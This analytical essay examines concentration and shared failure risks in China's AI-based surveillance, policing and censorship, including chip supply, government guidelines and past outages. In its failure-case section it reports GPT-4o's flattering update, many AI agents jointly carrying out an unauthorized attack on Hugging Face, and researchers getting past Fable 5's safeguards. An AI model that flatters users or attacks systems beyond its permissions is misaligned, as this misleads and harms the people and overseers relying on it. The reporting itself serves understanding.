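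Censorship seems to share the least technology with the other functions. The state makes internet companies censor their users, and Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have built tools for this, which they also sell to smaller companies. A small company that buys Tencent's tool also gets its mistakes, but these may differ from the mistakes DeepSeek makes in a police bureau. Human reviewers still interpret satire and coded speech. Ryan and colleagues examined more than 100 job advertisements for such reviewers and concluded that the system depends on them.

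The state is also paying for separate models to monitor Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, because DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle them too poorly for effective monitoring. This adds to the variety of models, but every office that relied on DeepSeek alone would have the same weakness in these languages, even if many different integrators had installed it.

### Platforms laid over a divided bureaucracy

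*The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (Rinaldi and Mei, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, helps explain how dependence on AI can grow while agencies stay divided. It examines "intelligentization", the Chinese security world's term for bringing AI into its work. Rinaldi and Mei argue that Xi Jinping has centralised political authority over internal security without unifying the agencies that carry it out. AI platforms can give the centre a better view of what those agencies are doing, but leave their organisation largely unchanged. Rinaldi and Mei call this a workaround, and find that AI adoption is uneven.

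Suppose a city's police and licensing bureau keep separate files on a resident named Lin. Merging the two offices would mean a fight over budgets and posts. The city can avoid that fight by having both send their records to one platform, where a model links them. Each office keeps its own staff and chain of command, but now learns through the platform what the other knows about Lin. If the model confuses her with someone else, it can mislead both offices.

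Rinaldi and Mei warn that platforms of this kind may create new single points of failure, parts whose breakdown stops everything that relies on them. ChinaFile found that purchasing was fragmented, and separate systems limit the spread of a fault, but agencies can remain as separate as they were in 2020 and still come to depend on a shared platform. Uneven adoption limits the danger for now, because a platform's failure cannot stop police work in a county that has not joined it.

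Some systems already serve the whole country. Chinese authorities have built models that look for signs of fraud, such as repeated video calls from unknown accounts, and can send warnings to local police. If the models miss a new kind of fraud, no local force will get a warning from them, whichever companies supply its cameras.

Other national programmes could converge on one AI model or use many. In early 2026, eight government departments ordered an expansion of AI checks on public tenders, first in selected provinces and cities and then across the country by the end of 2027. Provinces could all copy Hefei's iFlyTek model, or each could commission its own, which would produce dozens of different models.

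### Judging each layer

There is no public evidence that one model family runs China's surveillance, policing, censorship and administration. DeepSeek comes closest, with announced uses in policing, prisons, prosecution and administration. But camera networks also need vision models, and the largest internet companies have their own censorship tools. The judgments below are inferences from this incomplete evidence.

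| Layer | How concentrated? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Really concentrated, though no reliable share exists | Hikvision is the largest maker, and bids by its distributors hide how much equipment it supplies |
| Edge chips | Unknown | One unnamed person links Hikvision to Fullhan, and buyers rarely name the chip |
| Networks and cloud | Concentrated in some cities, unknown nationally | Baidu hosts parts of Pudong's network, while AI PCs elsewhere move work out of data centres |
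| Data platforms | Low nationally, growing within cities and provinces | Local governments commission their own platforms, which join the records of more agencies |
| Vision models | Unknown, possibly growing | Manufacturers now build them into cameras and say little about their origins |
| Language models | Growing, with no reliable share | Offices in six provinces and province-level cities announced uses of DeepSeek within two months |
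| Local integrators | Probably low | Many distributors and local companies do the work, though iFlyTek has a wide reach in the justice system |

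## Does scarce computing power push the state towards a few models?

Chinese agencies have mostly bought their technology separately, but a shortage of AI chips could make this too expensive. A large model uses specialised chips every time it answers a question, so running one for thousands of offices takes many chips. American export controls and the limits of Chinese factories restrict how many China can get. Offices that share chips and models need fewer chips, so the shortage gives them a reason to share.

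The third step is flawed because offices can share a cluster (a group of connected chips) and still run different models on it. The shortage gives a province a strong reason to share chips, but only a weak one to settle on a single model. The government's own guidance is a stronger reason to share a model.

### The October 2025 guidelines

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued jointly with the state planning commission, cover how government offices should install and run large models. They list 13 suggested uses, including answering the public's questions, drafting documents, monitoring infrastructure through drones and cameras, and helping law enforcement staff find clues and write case reports. Their provisions differ by level of government.

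| Level | What the guidelines ask for |
|---|---|
| Central bodies | Those with the means may install chips and models centrally and offer them to the units below them |
| Provinces | They may do the same, and should build one platform to manage the chips, models and datasets in their territory |
| Prefectures, which are mostly cities | They should follow their province's requirements |
| Counties and below | "In principle", they should use the higher government's chips and models and not build their own |

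The aim is for one jurisdiction to build a system and many others to reuse it, which would prevent what the guidelines call "model silos". The two regulators also treat "fragmentation" as a security risk, although Landau would have seen some of it as protection. Their reason is presumably that many small installations are harder to protect than one large one.

If every province complied, a county's licensing office would no longer choose its own model, and a fault in a province's model could affect all of that province's counties. The faults could still differ between provinces. The text recommends no particular model or provider, according to CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated it.

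The guidelines often use the word "shall", but they describe themselves as a "basic reference" and list no penalties. They never name the police or the state security service. They address government departments at all levels, which would normally include local police bureaus, and they list law enforcement among their suggested uses. They therefore probably apply to ordinary, unclassified police work, as advice. They leave classified systems to the national secrecy authority, and that exclusion must cover much of what state security does. Under the guidelines, departments that report to a ministry, rather than to the local government, are to coordinate their own models and chips. State security now reports this way, so even if it followed the guidelines, it might build its own national system and stay off the provincial platforms.

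Under the security requirements, departments should test models before launch, keep logs, report incidents and prepare emergency plans. They should also guard against attempts to overload the system and against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads.

The guidelines' rules on human review are looser. Models should only assist staff, and departments should take reasonable steps against false output. The listed steps include manual review, automatic checks and having several models check one another's answers, but the guidelines don't require a person to approve each answer. Departments can only have models check one another if they have access to more than one, so the guidelines, which also warn against model silos, give provinces a reason to keep several models on one platform.

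### How many chips can China get?

Suppliers shipped about 2 million AI chips for data centres in China in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the market research firm IDC reported in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap* (Baptista and Pan, 2026). Nvidia, the American market leader, supplied 678,000 of them, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei supplied 572,000, up from just over 300,000.

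But Huawei's chips are much weaker. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the same total computing power on paper as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, which first shipped in 2022. It expects Nvidia to make the equivalent of 23 million H100s in the same year. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the processor with data. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has started to produce a more advanced type, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* (2026).

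Imports have added less computing power than American policy would allow. In January 2026 the United States began case-by-case reviews of sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful version of the H100. By May it had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies later obtained about 10,000 H200s each. About 600,000 more were still in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips, had not approved large imports. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes these figures to unnamed people.

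Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from the H200 and related chips in China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad, but this is becoming harder too. An American rule that took effect on 19 November bars data centres outside the United States from supplying significant computing power to Chinese clients without a licence. One analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* (2026) estimates that overseas data centres provide about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. Police forces are unlikely to process their files abroad, so the rule probably has little direct effect on them. But companies that lose capacity abroad will compete for chips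 at home. SMIC, the main manufacturer of advanced Chinese chips, is already running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the newest chips.

There is no public figure for how much computing power Chinese government agencies have. The agencies depend heavily on domestic chips, because in late 2025 officials told new data centres with any state funding to use only those. The two sources for Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025) did not know whether this applied nationwide. IDC lists government agencies among the buyers of specialised chips, a market dominated by Huawei and three other Chinese companies, but Baptista and Pan give no separate figure for the agencies. The state could also order its suppliers to serve the police first, and the shortage would then mainly affect companies.

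### What a province saves by pooling

An invented province has four agencies that all use large models. We assume that one chip can handle 20 requests at once and that each agency has 8,000 at once at its busiest time, so each needs 400 chips. Small models have already filtered the video, so the large models process only footage that may matter. Any chip can serve any agency, and nobody keeps spares. Each chip costs $20,000, Epoch AI's assumption for Huawei's Ascend 950DT. The example leaves out buildings, electricity, networks and staff.

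The agencies are busy at different times. Licensing staff work during office hours, people post most in the evening, and the police are busiest at night. The table shows how many chips each agency needs.

| Agency | Office hours | Evening | Night | Evening of unrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 300 | 400 | 200 | 800 |
| Policing | 200 | 300 | 400 | 800 |
| Censorship | 200 | 400 | 100 | 800 |
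| Administration | 400 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| **Total** | **1,100** | **1,200** | **700** | **2,500** |

With separate clusters, each of the four agencies must buy enough chips for its own busiest time, which takes 1,600 chips in total and costs $32 million. A shared pool only has to cover the time when their combined demand is highest, which is a normal evening. That takes 1,200 chips and costs $24 million, a quarter less.

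How many chips a shared pool saves depends on when each agency is busiest. If all four agencies needed their 400 chips at the same hour, the pool would need 1,600 and save nothing. If each needed its 400 only while the others were idle, 400 would be enough for all four.

Unrest makes the agencies' demand for computing power peak at the same time. Cameras pick up crowds, the police look up the people in them, and censors have many more posts about the unrest to review. In the example, these three agencies each need twice their usual maximum on the same evening. The pool can meet only 48% of the total demand, so requests queue up in all four offices even though nothing has broken.

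Separate clusters would do only slightly better, meeting 52% of demand. They have 400 more chips, but 300 of the licensing bureau's would sit idle while the other three agencies each got half of what they needed. But only a pool's operator can move chips to the most important work. It could give the censors all 800 chips they need and divide the remaining 400 between surveillance and the police. Pooling is risky in a crisis if nobody has set such priorities beforehand, or if the shared cluster fails.

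If each of mainland China's 31 provinces, regions and province-level cities had a pool of 1,200 chips, like the one in the example, they would need 37,200 in total. That is about 2.5% of Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output in 2026, and a determined government could probably secure that many. Ordinary office and police work would have to need many times more chips before the shortage forced agencies to share.

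Suppose a large model watched every surveillance camera continuously, and one chip could process video from 20 of them. One outside estimate puts the Skynet programme at 600 million cameras, so the state would need 30 million chips, or 20 years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate. If small models passed on footage from only one camera in 1,000 to the large model at any moment, the state would need 30,000 chips.

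### Sharing chips without sharing a model

Running a large model has a fixed cost that is hardest for small offices to cover. DeepSeek's V4 has up to a trillion parameters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). At one byte each, a trillion parameters take up about 1,000 gigabytes. An Ascend 950DT holds 144 gigabytes, so seven chips could barely store the model and would have almost no memory left to run it. An office would need about eight chips, at a cost of $160,000, to use the model at all. If 100 counties each ran their own copy, they would tie up 800 chips, most of them idle for much of the day.

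A county therefore has good reason to use the province's model, but the province has much less reason to offer only one. Keeping three more models of the same size permanently loaded would take 24 chips, or 2% of the pool in the example. The operator could still move chips between models as demand changed, keeping most of the saving.

The choice matters because sharing chips links outages, whereas sharing a model links errors.

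| | Different models | Same model |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate clusters** | Most outages and errors stay in one office | Errors recur in every office, but outages need not |
| **Shared cluster** | One outage stops every office, but errors need not recur | One outage stops every office, and errors recur too |

Each extra model still takes money and effort, because engineers must test it, adapt it to local work and make it run well on the available chips. The last task can be expensive in China, where chipmakers use different and fairly closed software. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, considers moving models between chip platforms costly, according to *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

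The chips a government buys can influence which model it uses. DeepSeek worked with Huawei before it released V4 and optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. A province that has bought Ascend chips may find DeepSeek the easiest large model to run, even if it would have preferred another. Huawei wants its chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026), so it has a commercial reason to weaken this link. Other developers are also working to make their models portable. When SenseTime released a small model called SenseNova Loop-9B in November 2026, more than ten Chinese chipmakers had it running on their hardware the same day.

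### What could keep several models in use

China has several families of capable open-weight models, including DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM and Xiaomi's MiMo. If they are close in ability, a province loses little by choosing a less popular one or offering several. It can also switch to a rival family if a new version of its usual model disappoints.

However, the shortage may reduce this variety, because developers also need chips to train new models. *Hindustan Times* expects Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to cope best, since they have large stockpiles and get priority for Chinese chips. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai are much more exposed, because they don't make a profit and need new models to attract investors. If some of them stopped releasing models, agencies could keep using their existing copies, but these would gradually become outdated and perhaps nobody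 would fix their faults. Agencies would then have reason to switch to models from the remaining developers. This process would be slower than the one in the original argument, but it may have a stronger effect, because a province cannot avoid it by buying more chips for its own pool.

Small models counteract the push towards a few models. A model with nine billion parameters, the size suggested by the name SenseNova Loop-9B, takes up nine gigabytes at one byte per parameter and fits easily on one chip. Offices that only need to sort complaints or spot a stolen car can run such a model on a local server, and districts are already buying cameras and servers that analyse video on the spot. The shortage of computing power encourages this because each camera that filters its own footage frees capacity in the data centre. Local filtering also makes a shared outage less likely, although cameras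 with the same built-in model would still miss the same things.

Local governments may also prefer local suppliers, which bring jobs and tax revenue and are easier to influence. The evidence is indirect. Wuxi's police chose local companies for their robots, and Hefei turned to iFlyTek, which is based there. The October 2025 guidelines warn against "redundant or ineffective construction", which suggests that regulators were worried about offices building their own systems. The phrase "in principle" leaves room for counties to keep doing so. But a county's local supplier may still install DeepSeek, which would give the county the same model as its neighbours.

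## How can one fault reach every agency at the same time?

Agencies that share a model usually share other things too. Lin's four offices might rent space in one data centre, take updates from one supplier and log in through one identity system. A fault can reach all of them in five main ways: through a shared data centre, update channel, set of model weights, or login or licence, or through a supplier withdrawing its service. A fault in the weights causes wrong judgments, a bad update can cause either wrong judgments or an outage, and the other three mainly cause outages.

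No recorded case involves a state's whole coercive apparatus, so the evidence comes from ordinary computer systems and from AI models that companies and the public use.

### A fire in a government data centre

When a data centre fails, every office that depends on it loses service almost at once. A second site can take over only if it has recent copies of the software and records, and staff know how to make the switch.

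In September 2025, batteries caught fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon. Hundreds of government systems went offline, including digital identity cards and the post office's banking services. The fire destroyed only some of the equipment, but operators shut down much of the rest to protect it, and recovery took weeks. Officials also lost files on a shared government drive that had no backup at another site.

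The agencies affected by the fire did different work with different software, but they failed together because their servers were in the same building. A security apparatus that kept all its servers in one place would run the same risk whether it used one AI model or fifty. The fire is weaker evidence of how long surveillance or policing would stay down, because it mainly hit civilian services and a state might protect its police systems better.

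After a fire like the one in Daejeon, the model would be one of the easier things to replace, because anyone who has downloaded the same version has an identical copy. There may be no other copy of Lin's police file. A state with spare chips could have its model running again long before it recovered its records of the people it had been watching.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

A shared update channel lets a supplier change the software on many machines at once, so a bad update spreads as fast as the machines download it.

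CrowdStrike is an American company whose Falcon software watches computers for signs of an attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it released a faulty file for Windows machines, which it withdrew 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million machines, GeekWire reported. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the affected ones belonged to airlines and other organisations that run critical services.

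CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. The file contained patterns for Falcon to compare with activity on the machine. The format allowed for 21 pieces of information about that activity, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. This did no harm for months, because every earlier pattern accepted anything in the 21st position, so Falcon never tried to read it. One of the patterns released on 19 July required a particular value there. When Falcon tried to read the missing 21st item, it accessed an invalid part of the computer's memory and crashed Windows.

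CrowdStrike's tests had missed the fault because they also accepted anything in the 21st position. An automatic checker approved the new patterns because it was built on the assumption that Falcon would supply all 21 items. Four earlier releases of this type had worked, which made the company more confident in its checks.

CrowdStrike released its main software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the faulty file went through a separate channel, built for responding quickly to new threats, that had no stages. Customers who had kept an older version could therefore receive the file at the same time as everyone else. Mac and Linux computers were safe, as were Windows machines that were offline during the 78 minutes when the file was being distributed.

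Repair took much longer, because withdrawing the file did not fix machines that had already crashed. Fixing one meant starting it in Windows's restricted "safe mode" and deleting the file. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, ten days after the crash. These percentages include machines that never crashed, so they make the repair look more complete than it was. For example, if a third of all installations had crashed, 97% online would mean that about 9% of the crashed machines were still down.

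The case shows that programs can fail together even when each runs on its owner's machine. Four agencies with local copies of a model would face this risk if one supplier could update all the copies at once. However, the faulty file was separate from Falcon's AI models, and the fault it caused was obvious, so a police officer with a dead screen would know to use a radio or a paper file instead.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

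In April 2025, OpenAI released a faulty update that made GPT-4o overly agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Nobody lost service, but users got the flattering model until the older one was restored.

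OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked useful when tested separately. It believes that together they weakened the main training signal that had limited the flattery. It had also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI launched it because the other results were good.

A trial on a few ordinary Windows machines would probably have exposed CrowdStrike's fault within minutes. OpenAI's trial missed its model's fault because it measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery. A police model with the same tendency to flatter might pass a trial in one district because officers were pleased that it agreed with their suspicions. A better test would be to give the model two copies of the same file, one with an officer's note calling Lin dangerous and the other with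 a note calling her harmless, and check whether her rating changed.

OpenAI did not measure how many decisions the update made worse, and chatbot users are not police officers, so we can't tell from this case how much harm a flattering police model would do. But the fault might well last longer in a police system, because ChatGPT's users could see its answers and complain, whereas Lin may never learn that she has a risk rating.

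### Faults already present in every copy

Every copy of the model has the blind spots in the shared weights from the day it is installed, so a fault doesn't have to spread from one agency to another. If the base model misreads the dialect of Lin's neighbours, all four offices could misinterpret a protest in that dialect on the same day.

To fix the fault, the state would have to retrain the base model or use another one that can read the dialect. Engineers could sometimes filter the faulty model's inputs instead, but they would first have to know what to filter. Moving to another data centre or restoring an earlier version with the same fault would not help.

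There is recent evidence that many AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) can go wrong together. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents joined the same unauthorized attack on the AI company Hugging Face. These agents exchanged messages, so their behaviour cannot show what separate copies would have done. They were also not all copies of one model, although Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title reports that an internal OpenAI model was the main one involved. The case is most relevant to security systems that can pass messages to one another. It is weak evidence about four offices that only happen to run the same model.

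### Locked out of a working model

All four offices may use the same system to check who is logging in. If that system breaks, the model still works but nobody new can log in to use it. People who are already logged in may be able to work until their session ends, so an office where officers log in at the start of each shift could lose access gradually over a day.

A licence can cause the same problem if the software has to check with a central server that the licence is still valid. Running local copies does not prevent this, because each copy may contact the same server. An office that uses a free model such as DeepSeek may still depend on an integrator's software with a licence that expires.

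Engineers can prevent a total lockout by giving each office a few emergency accounts that work without the central login, and by letting licensed software run for some weeks without contacting the server. But an intruder who steals an emergency account can bypass the central login, so a state that feared spies more than outages might refuse to allow them.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A supplier that runs a model on its own servers can cut off every customer at once, by choice or under government orders. Anthropic, an American AI company, did this on 12 June 2026, three days after it released Claude Fable 5. It had also released Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations.

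Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order the company received at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

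The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify weaknesses in software. Anthropic objected that less capable models could find the same weaknesses. The order also covered Mythos 5, although the researchers had reported a problem with Fable 5.

An order about foreigners led to a shutdown for everyone because of American export law. The law firm Steptoe explains that giving a foreign national access inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. An executive quoted in Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* said the shutdown took under 90 minutes. Anthropic's statement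 confirms only that the company was acting on the day the order arrived.

Users still had other models, and The Next Web's *Fable 5 was beating GPT 5.5 on every major benchmark* reports that developers went back to Anthropic's older ones or to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These were less capable. Fable 5 had solved 80.3% of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, while GPT-5.5 had solved only 58.6%. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026) advised companies to pause work that could not tolerate a weaker model and warned that some of it might have to go back to people. But it judged the immediate effect limited because Fable 5 had been available for only three days.

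Access returned in stages. In the last week of June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on 1 July, after about 18 days. *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026) describes alarm among European and Canadian leaders at how suddenly the American government could cut off their access.

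An authoritarian state that rented its main model from a foreign company would be exposed in the same way. The company might also object to the work. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for surveillance, and the department labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". Chinese police who run downloaded copies of DeepSeek face much less danger, because the developer cannot switch off those copies and is also subject to Chinese law. The Fable 5 case also doesn't show how agencies would cope after relying on one model for years, since few of its users had had time to build much around it.

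Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a separate classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique. The classifier blocked it in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. A state could similarly cover a known blind spot in its shared model, for instance with a filter that flags posts in the misread dialect for human review. The filter would produce more false positives, and if every office received it through the same update channel, any mistake in it would reach them all.

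### What local copies change

The table compares three arrangements: a model hosted in one data centre for all the offices, local copies on each office's own machines that the offices update together, and local copies that they update separately. The entries are inferences from how these systems work.

| Route | One hosted model | Local copies updated together | Local copies updated separately |
|---|---|---|---|
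| Shared data centre | Outage in every office | No shared outage if each office has its own site | No shared outage if each office has its own site |
| Shared update channel | Outage or wrong judgments in every office at once | Outage or wrong judgments in every office within minutes or hours | The fault stays in the first offices if someone notices it in time |
| Shared weights | Same blind spot everywhere | Same blind spot everywhere | Same blind spot everywhere, until each office repairs its copy |
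| Shared login or licence | Every office locked out | Every office locked out if all copies depend on the same check | Every office locked out if all copies depend on the same check |
| Supplier's withdrawal | Outage in every office | Copies keep running but get no more updates | Copies keep running but get no more updates |

Local copies therefore protect the offices against a fire or a supplier's withdrawal, but they don't remove a blind spot in the model. They may even make the blind spot harder to fix, because engineers have to change every copy instead of one.

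Separate updates also make some faults easier to find, as Landau expected overlapping agencies to do. If the police install an update on Monday and the surveillance office waits until Friday, Lin's rating may suddenly rise in the police system but stay the same in the surveillance office's.

### The price of staggered updates

Suppose the four offices install each update one day apart, and it takes 36 hours to discover that an update is bad. The first office has the fault for 36 hours and the second for 12, a total of two office-days. The other two never install it. If all four had installed it at the same time, the total would have been six office-days.

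If the update instead repairs a known blind spot, the offices wait zero, one, two and three days for it, which adds six office-days of errors compared with updating together. In this example, staggering prevents four office-days of errors for each bad update and adds six for each urgent repair. If every office-day of errors does equal harm, staggering is worthwhile only when there are more than three bad updates for every two urgent repairs.

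The best delay also depends on how quickly people notice the fault, and no delay will stop a fault that nobody notices. CrowdStrike's file crashed machines so soon that pausing for an hour between small groups of them might have prevented most of the damage. OpenAI took about three days from the start of its GPT-4o update's release to recognise what was wrong. With one day between offices, at least three of the four would have installed a similar update by then.

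A state that staggers ordinary updates but sends urgent repairs to every office at once could still spread a fault to all of them. CrowdStrike had a similar arrangement, and the faulty file went out through its fast channel. The company has since added stages to that channel and now lets customers choose when and where to install the files. A customer who waits is safer from a bad file but goes longer without protection against new kinds of attack.

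## What happened when China's digital control systems broke down?

China's internet filter and pandemic health codes have failed publicly, for between an hour and most of a day. Nobody has traced any of these failures to a foundation model, but they are still the best evidence of what happens when a Chinese control system breaks. Nearly all of them left people more restricted than before.

### The Great Firewall in August 2025

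The Great Firewall is a collection of devices that filter internet traffic between China and the rest of the world. It usually lets a connection through unless it detects something forbidden, such as the name of a blocked website. But from about 00:34 to 01:48 Beijing time on 20 August 2025, it broke all connections, in both directions, on port 443, the numbered channel that encrypted websites normally use. As a result, people in China could not open most foreign sites for about 74 minutes.

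In *Analysis of the GFW's Unconditional Port 443 Block on August 20, 2025*, Wu took measurements during the block, after users alerted the censorship research group GFW Report. Wu tried to connect from a rented computer in Beijing to one abroad, and from several places abroad to China, and recorded the messages that came back. A connection begins with a request from one computer and a reply from the other. When the request came from Beijing, the request and the reply each triggered three forged "reset" messages, which seem to come from the other computer and tell the recipient to drop the connection. When the request came from abroad, only the Chinese server's reply triggered them. Other common ports, including 22, 80 and 8443, still worked. Wu also tried to scan all 65,535 ports, but the block ended before the scan ran.

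Researchers can often tell the firewall's devices apart by small regularities in the messages they forge. After the block, Wu requested YouTube from the same Beijing computer, through the same foreign address, to trigger resets from the firewall's ordinary devices and compare them with those of 20 August. None of them matched. The closest device in earlier research sends three identical resets, whereas the 20 August resets contained values that increased from one to the next. In one set, the field that normally tells the other computer how much data to send contained 2072, then 2073, then 2074. Wu concludes that the cause was either an uncatalogued device or a known one in a new or faulty configuration.

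The measurements can't show whether anyone intended the block. CircleID's *China Temporarily Cuts Itself Off from the Global Internet* repeats a suggestion that Beijing was testing its ability to isolate the country, but offers no evidence for it and identifies no political event that night. The hour would suit either a test or maintenance that went wrong. Huawei Cloud (2025) confirmed in a notice that customers of China's three main carriers could not reach its international website on port 443 from 00:30 to 01:48. Huawei reported this to the carriers as a fault, so it apparently had no warning. This is only weak evidence against a test, because the authorities might have kept one secret.

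When the firewall failed, it blocked traffic rather than letting forbidden material through, so officials did not need a substitute for it. According to CircleID, the block also interrupted Apple and Tesla services that rely on foreign servers.

A different fault in the same device could have let connections through instead of blocking them. In one of Wu's recordings, the first forged reset reached Beijing about 7 milliseconds after the request, and the foreign server's real reply still arrived about 114 milliseconds later. The device was therefore adding forged resets without stopping the real reply. If it had stopped sending resets, the connection would probably have succeeded, unless another part of the firewall blocked it.

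### The wrong address for every website in January 2014

An earlier malfunction cut people off from Chinese websites as well as foreign ones. When someone types a website's name, the Domain Name System (DNS) looks up the numerical address of the computer that hosts it. The Great Firewall blocks some sites by answering these lookups with a false address. On the afternoon of 21 January 2014, it gave the same false address for every name.

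GreatFire's *Internet outage in China on Jan 21* reports that the firewall sent false answers from about 15:15 to 15:39. Chinese DNS servers stored these answers and kept giving them out until internet providers began clearing them by hand at about 16:00. GreatFire puts the main disruption at about an hour. Kerner (2014), in *DNS Poisoning Suspected Cause of Huge Internet Outage in China*, gives eight hours, which may include the last servers to recover. Even Baidu, China's main search engine, was unreachable. Programs that used numerical addresses directly, such as the messaging service QQ, kept working.

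GreatFire opposes Chinese censorship, but it has good technical evidence that the firewall was responsible. People in China received the false address even when they sent lookups to Google's DNS server, which was giving correct answers elsewhere. This counts against the suspicion, reported in CIO's *China blames Internet outage on hacking attack*, that hackers had taken over a central DNS server in China. GreatFire also regularly sends lookups from China to foreign addresses where no DNS server exists, so any answer must come from the firewall. That afternoon, it received answers for every name.

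The cause of the malfunction is less certain. Sources told Reuters that human error was likely, according to Dawn's *Massive Internet outage sparks Great Firewall scrutiny in China* (2014). GreatFire suggests that someone trying to block the address accidentally entered it as the answer to every lookup. It also suggests that its own hard-to-block copies of banned sites might have overloaded the firewall, but it has only circumstantial evidence for this.

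The false address belonged to Dynamic Internet Technology, an American company that helps people evade Chinese censorship. Dawn reports that the firewall redirected hundreds of millions of people there. GreatFire found that the server did not respond, probably because the traffic had overwhelmed it, so in practice the failure blocked people's access to websites. The next day, the company briefly used the same address for a copy of a news site run by groups linked to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. If that copy had been online a day earlier, on a server that could handle the traffic, the firewall would have sent a large part of the country to banned news.

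### Xi'an's health code

During the pandemic, people in China had to show a code on their phones to take a bus, enter a shop or leave a city. The code turned yellow or red if they had visited an area with an infection. Xi'an, a city of more than 12 million people, put this code and residents' test results in one app. More than 200,000 shops and companies used the app, and officials used it to trace the contacts of infected people.

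On Sunday 19 December 2021, Xi’an ordered residents to show a negative COVID-19 test from the past 48 hours at public venues and workplaces. Tens of thousands queued for tests that night in freezing weather, according to Sixth Tone's *Xi’an Residents Report Health App Crashes Amid Virus Surge* (2021). On Monday morning, so many people tried to look up their results that the health app crashed, and the entry codes stopped working too.

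Xi'an's health code app was down for most of the day. Subway staff photographed identity cards instead, and one resident told Sixth Tone that people waited hours to enter a station. Global Times' *Health code system in Xi'an crashes on Monday* (2021) reports that a visitor from Beijing got into public places with a separate travel code, which still worked. Liu Jun, head of the city's data bureau, advised residents not to open the health code unless they needed to. Residents mocked him online because they needed it to go almost anywhere.

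At the end of December, an industry ministry official visited the city and told it to prevent another crash. But the app failed again at about 9:00 on 4 January 2022, as a new round of testing began. It was working again by about 10:30, according to Global Times' *Xi’an big data bureau head suspended from duty* (2022). Staff had to scan a resident's code before taking a sample, so many people could not get tested. The crash also made it harder for patients to get into hospitals, The Japan Times (2022) reported.

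The next day the city's Communist Party committee suspended Liu. Caixin's *Xi’an Data Chief Suspended Over Covid-19 Tracing App Crashes* (2022) links the suspension to the two crashes, although the committee cited only poor performance. Liu also had to write a self-criticism.

The authorities blamed the collapse of Xi'an's Covid-19 app on a surge in use to ten times the level before the outbreak. Sun (2022), in *Behind the Collapse of Xi'an Covid-19 App*, traces the problem to the system's design, because its builders had not intended it to display the results of mass testing. After the December crash, engineers raised its capacity to 40,000 queries per second, enough to answer one query from each of 12 million residents in five minutes. But opening the app may take several queries, and people whose screens stay blank usually try again, which adds to the load. The surge also caused a security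 filter to start blocking data.

Nearly ten companies worked on the app, and they disagreed about who was to blame. An unnamed source told Sun that the hosting company, Alibaba Cloud, had made a DNS error. Alibaba Cloud denied this and said its platform had run smoothly throughout.

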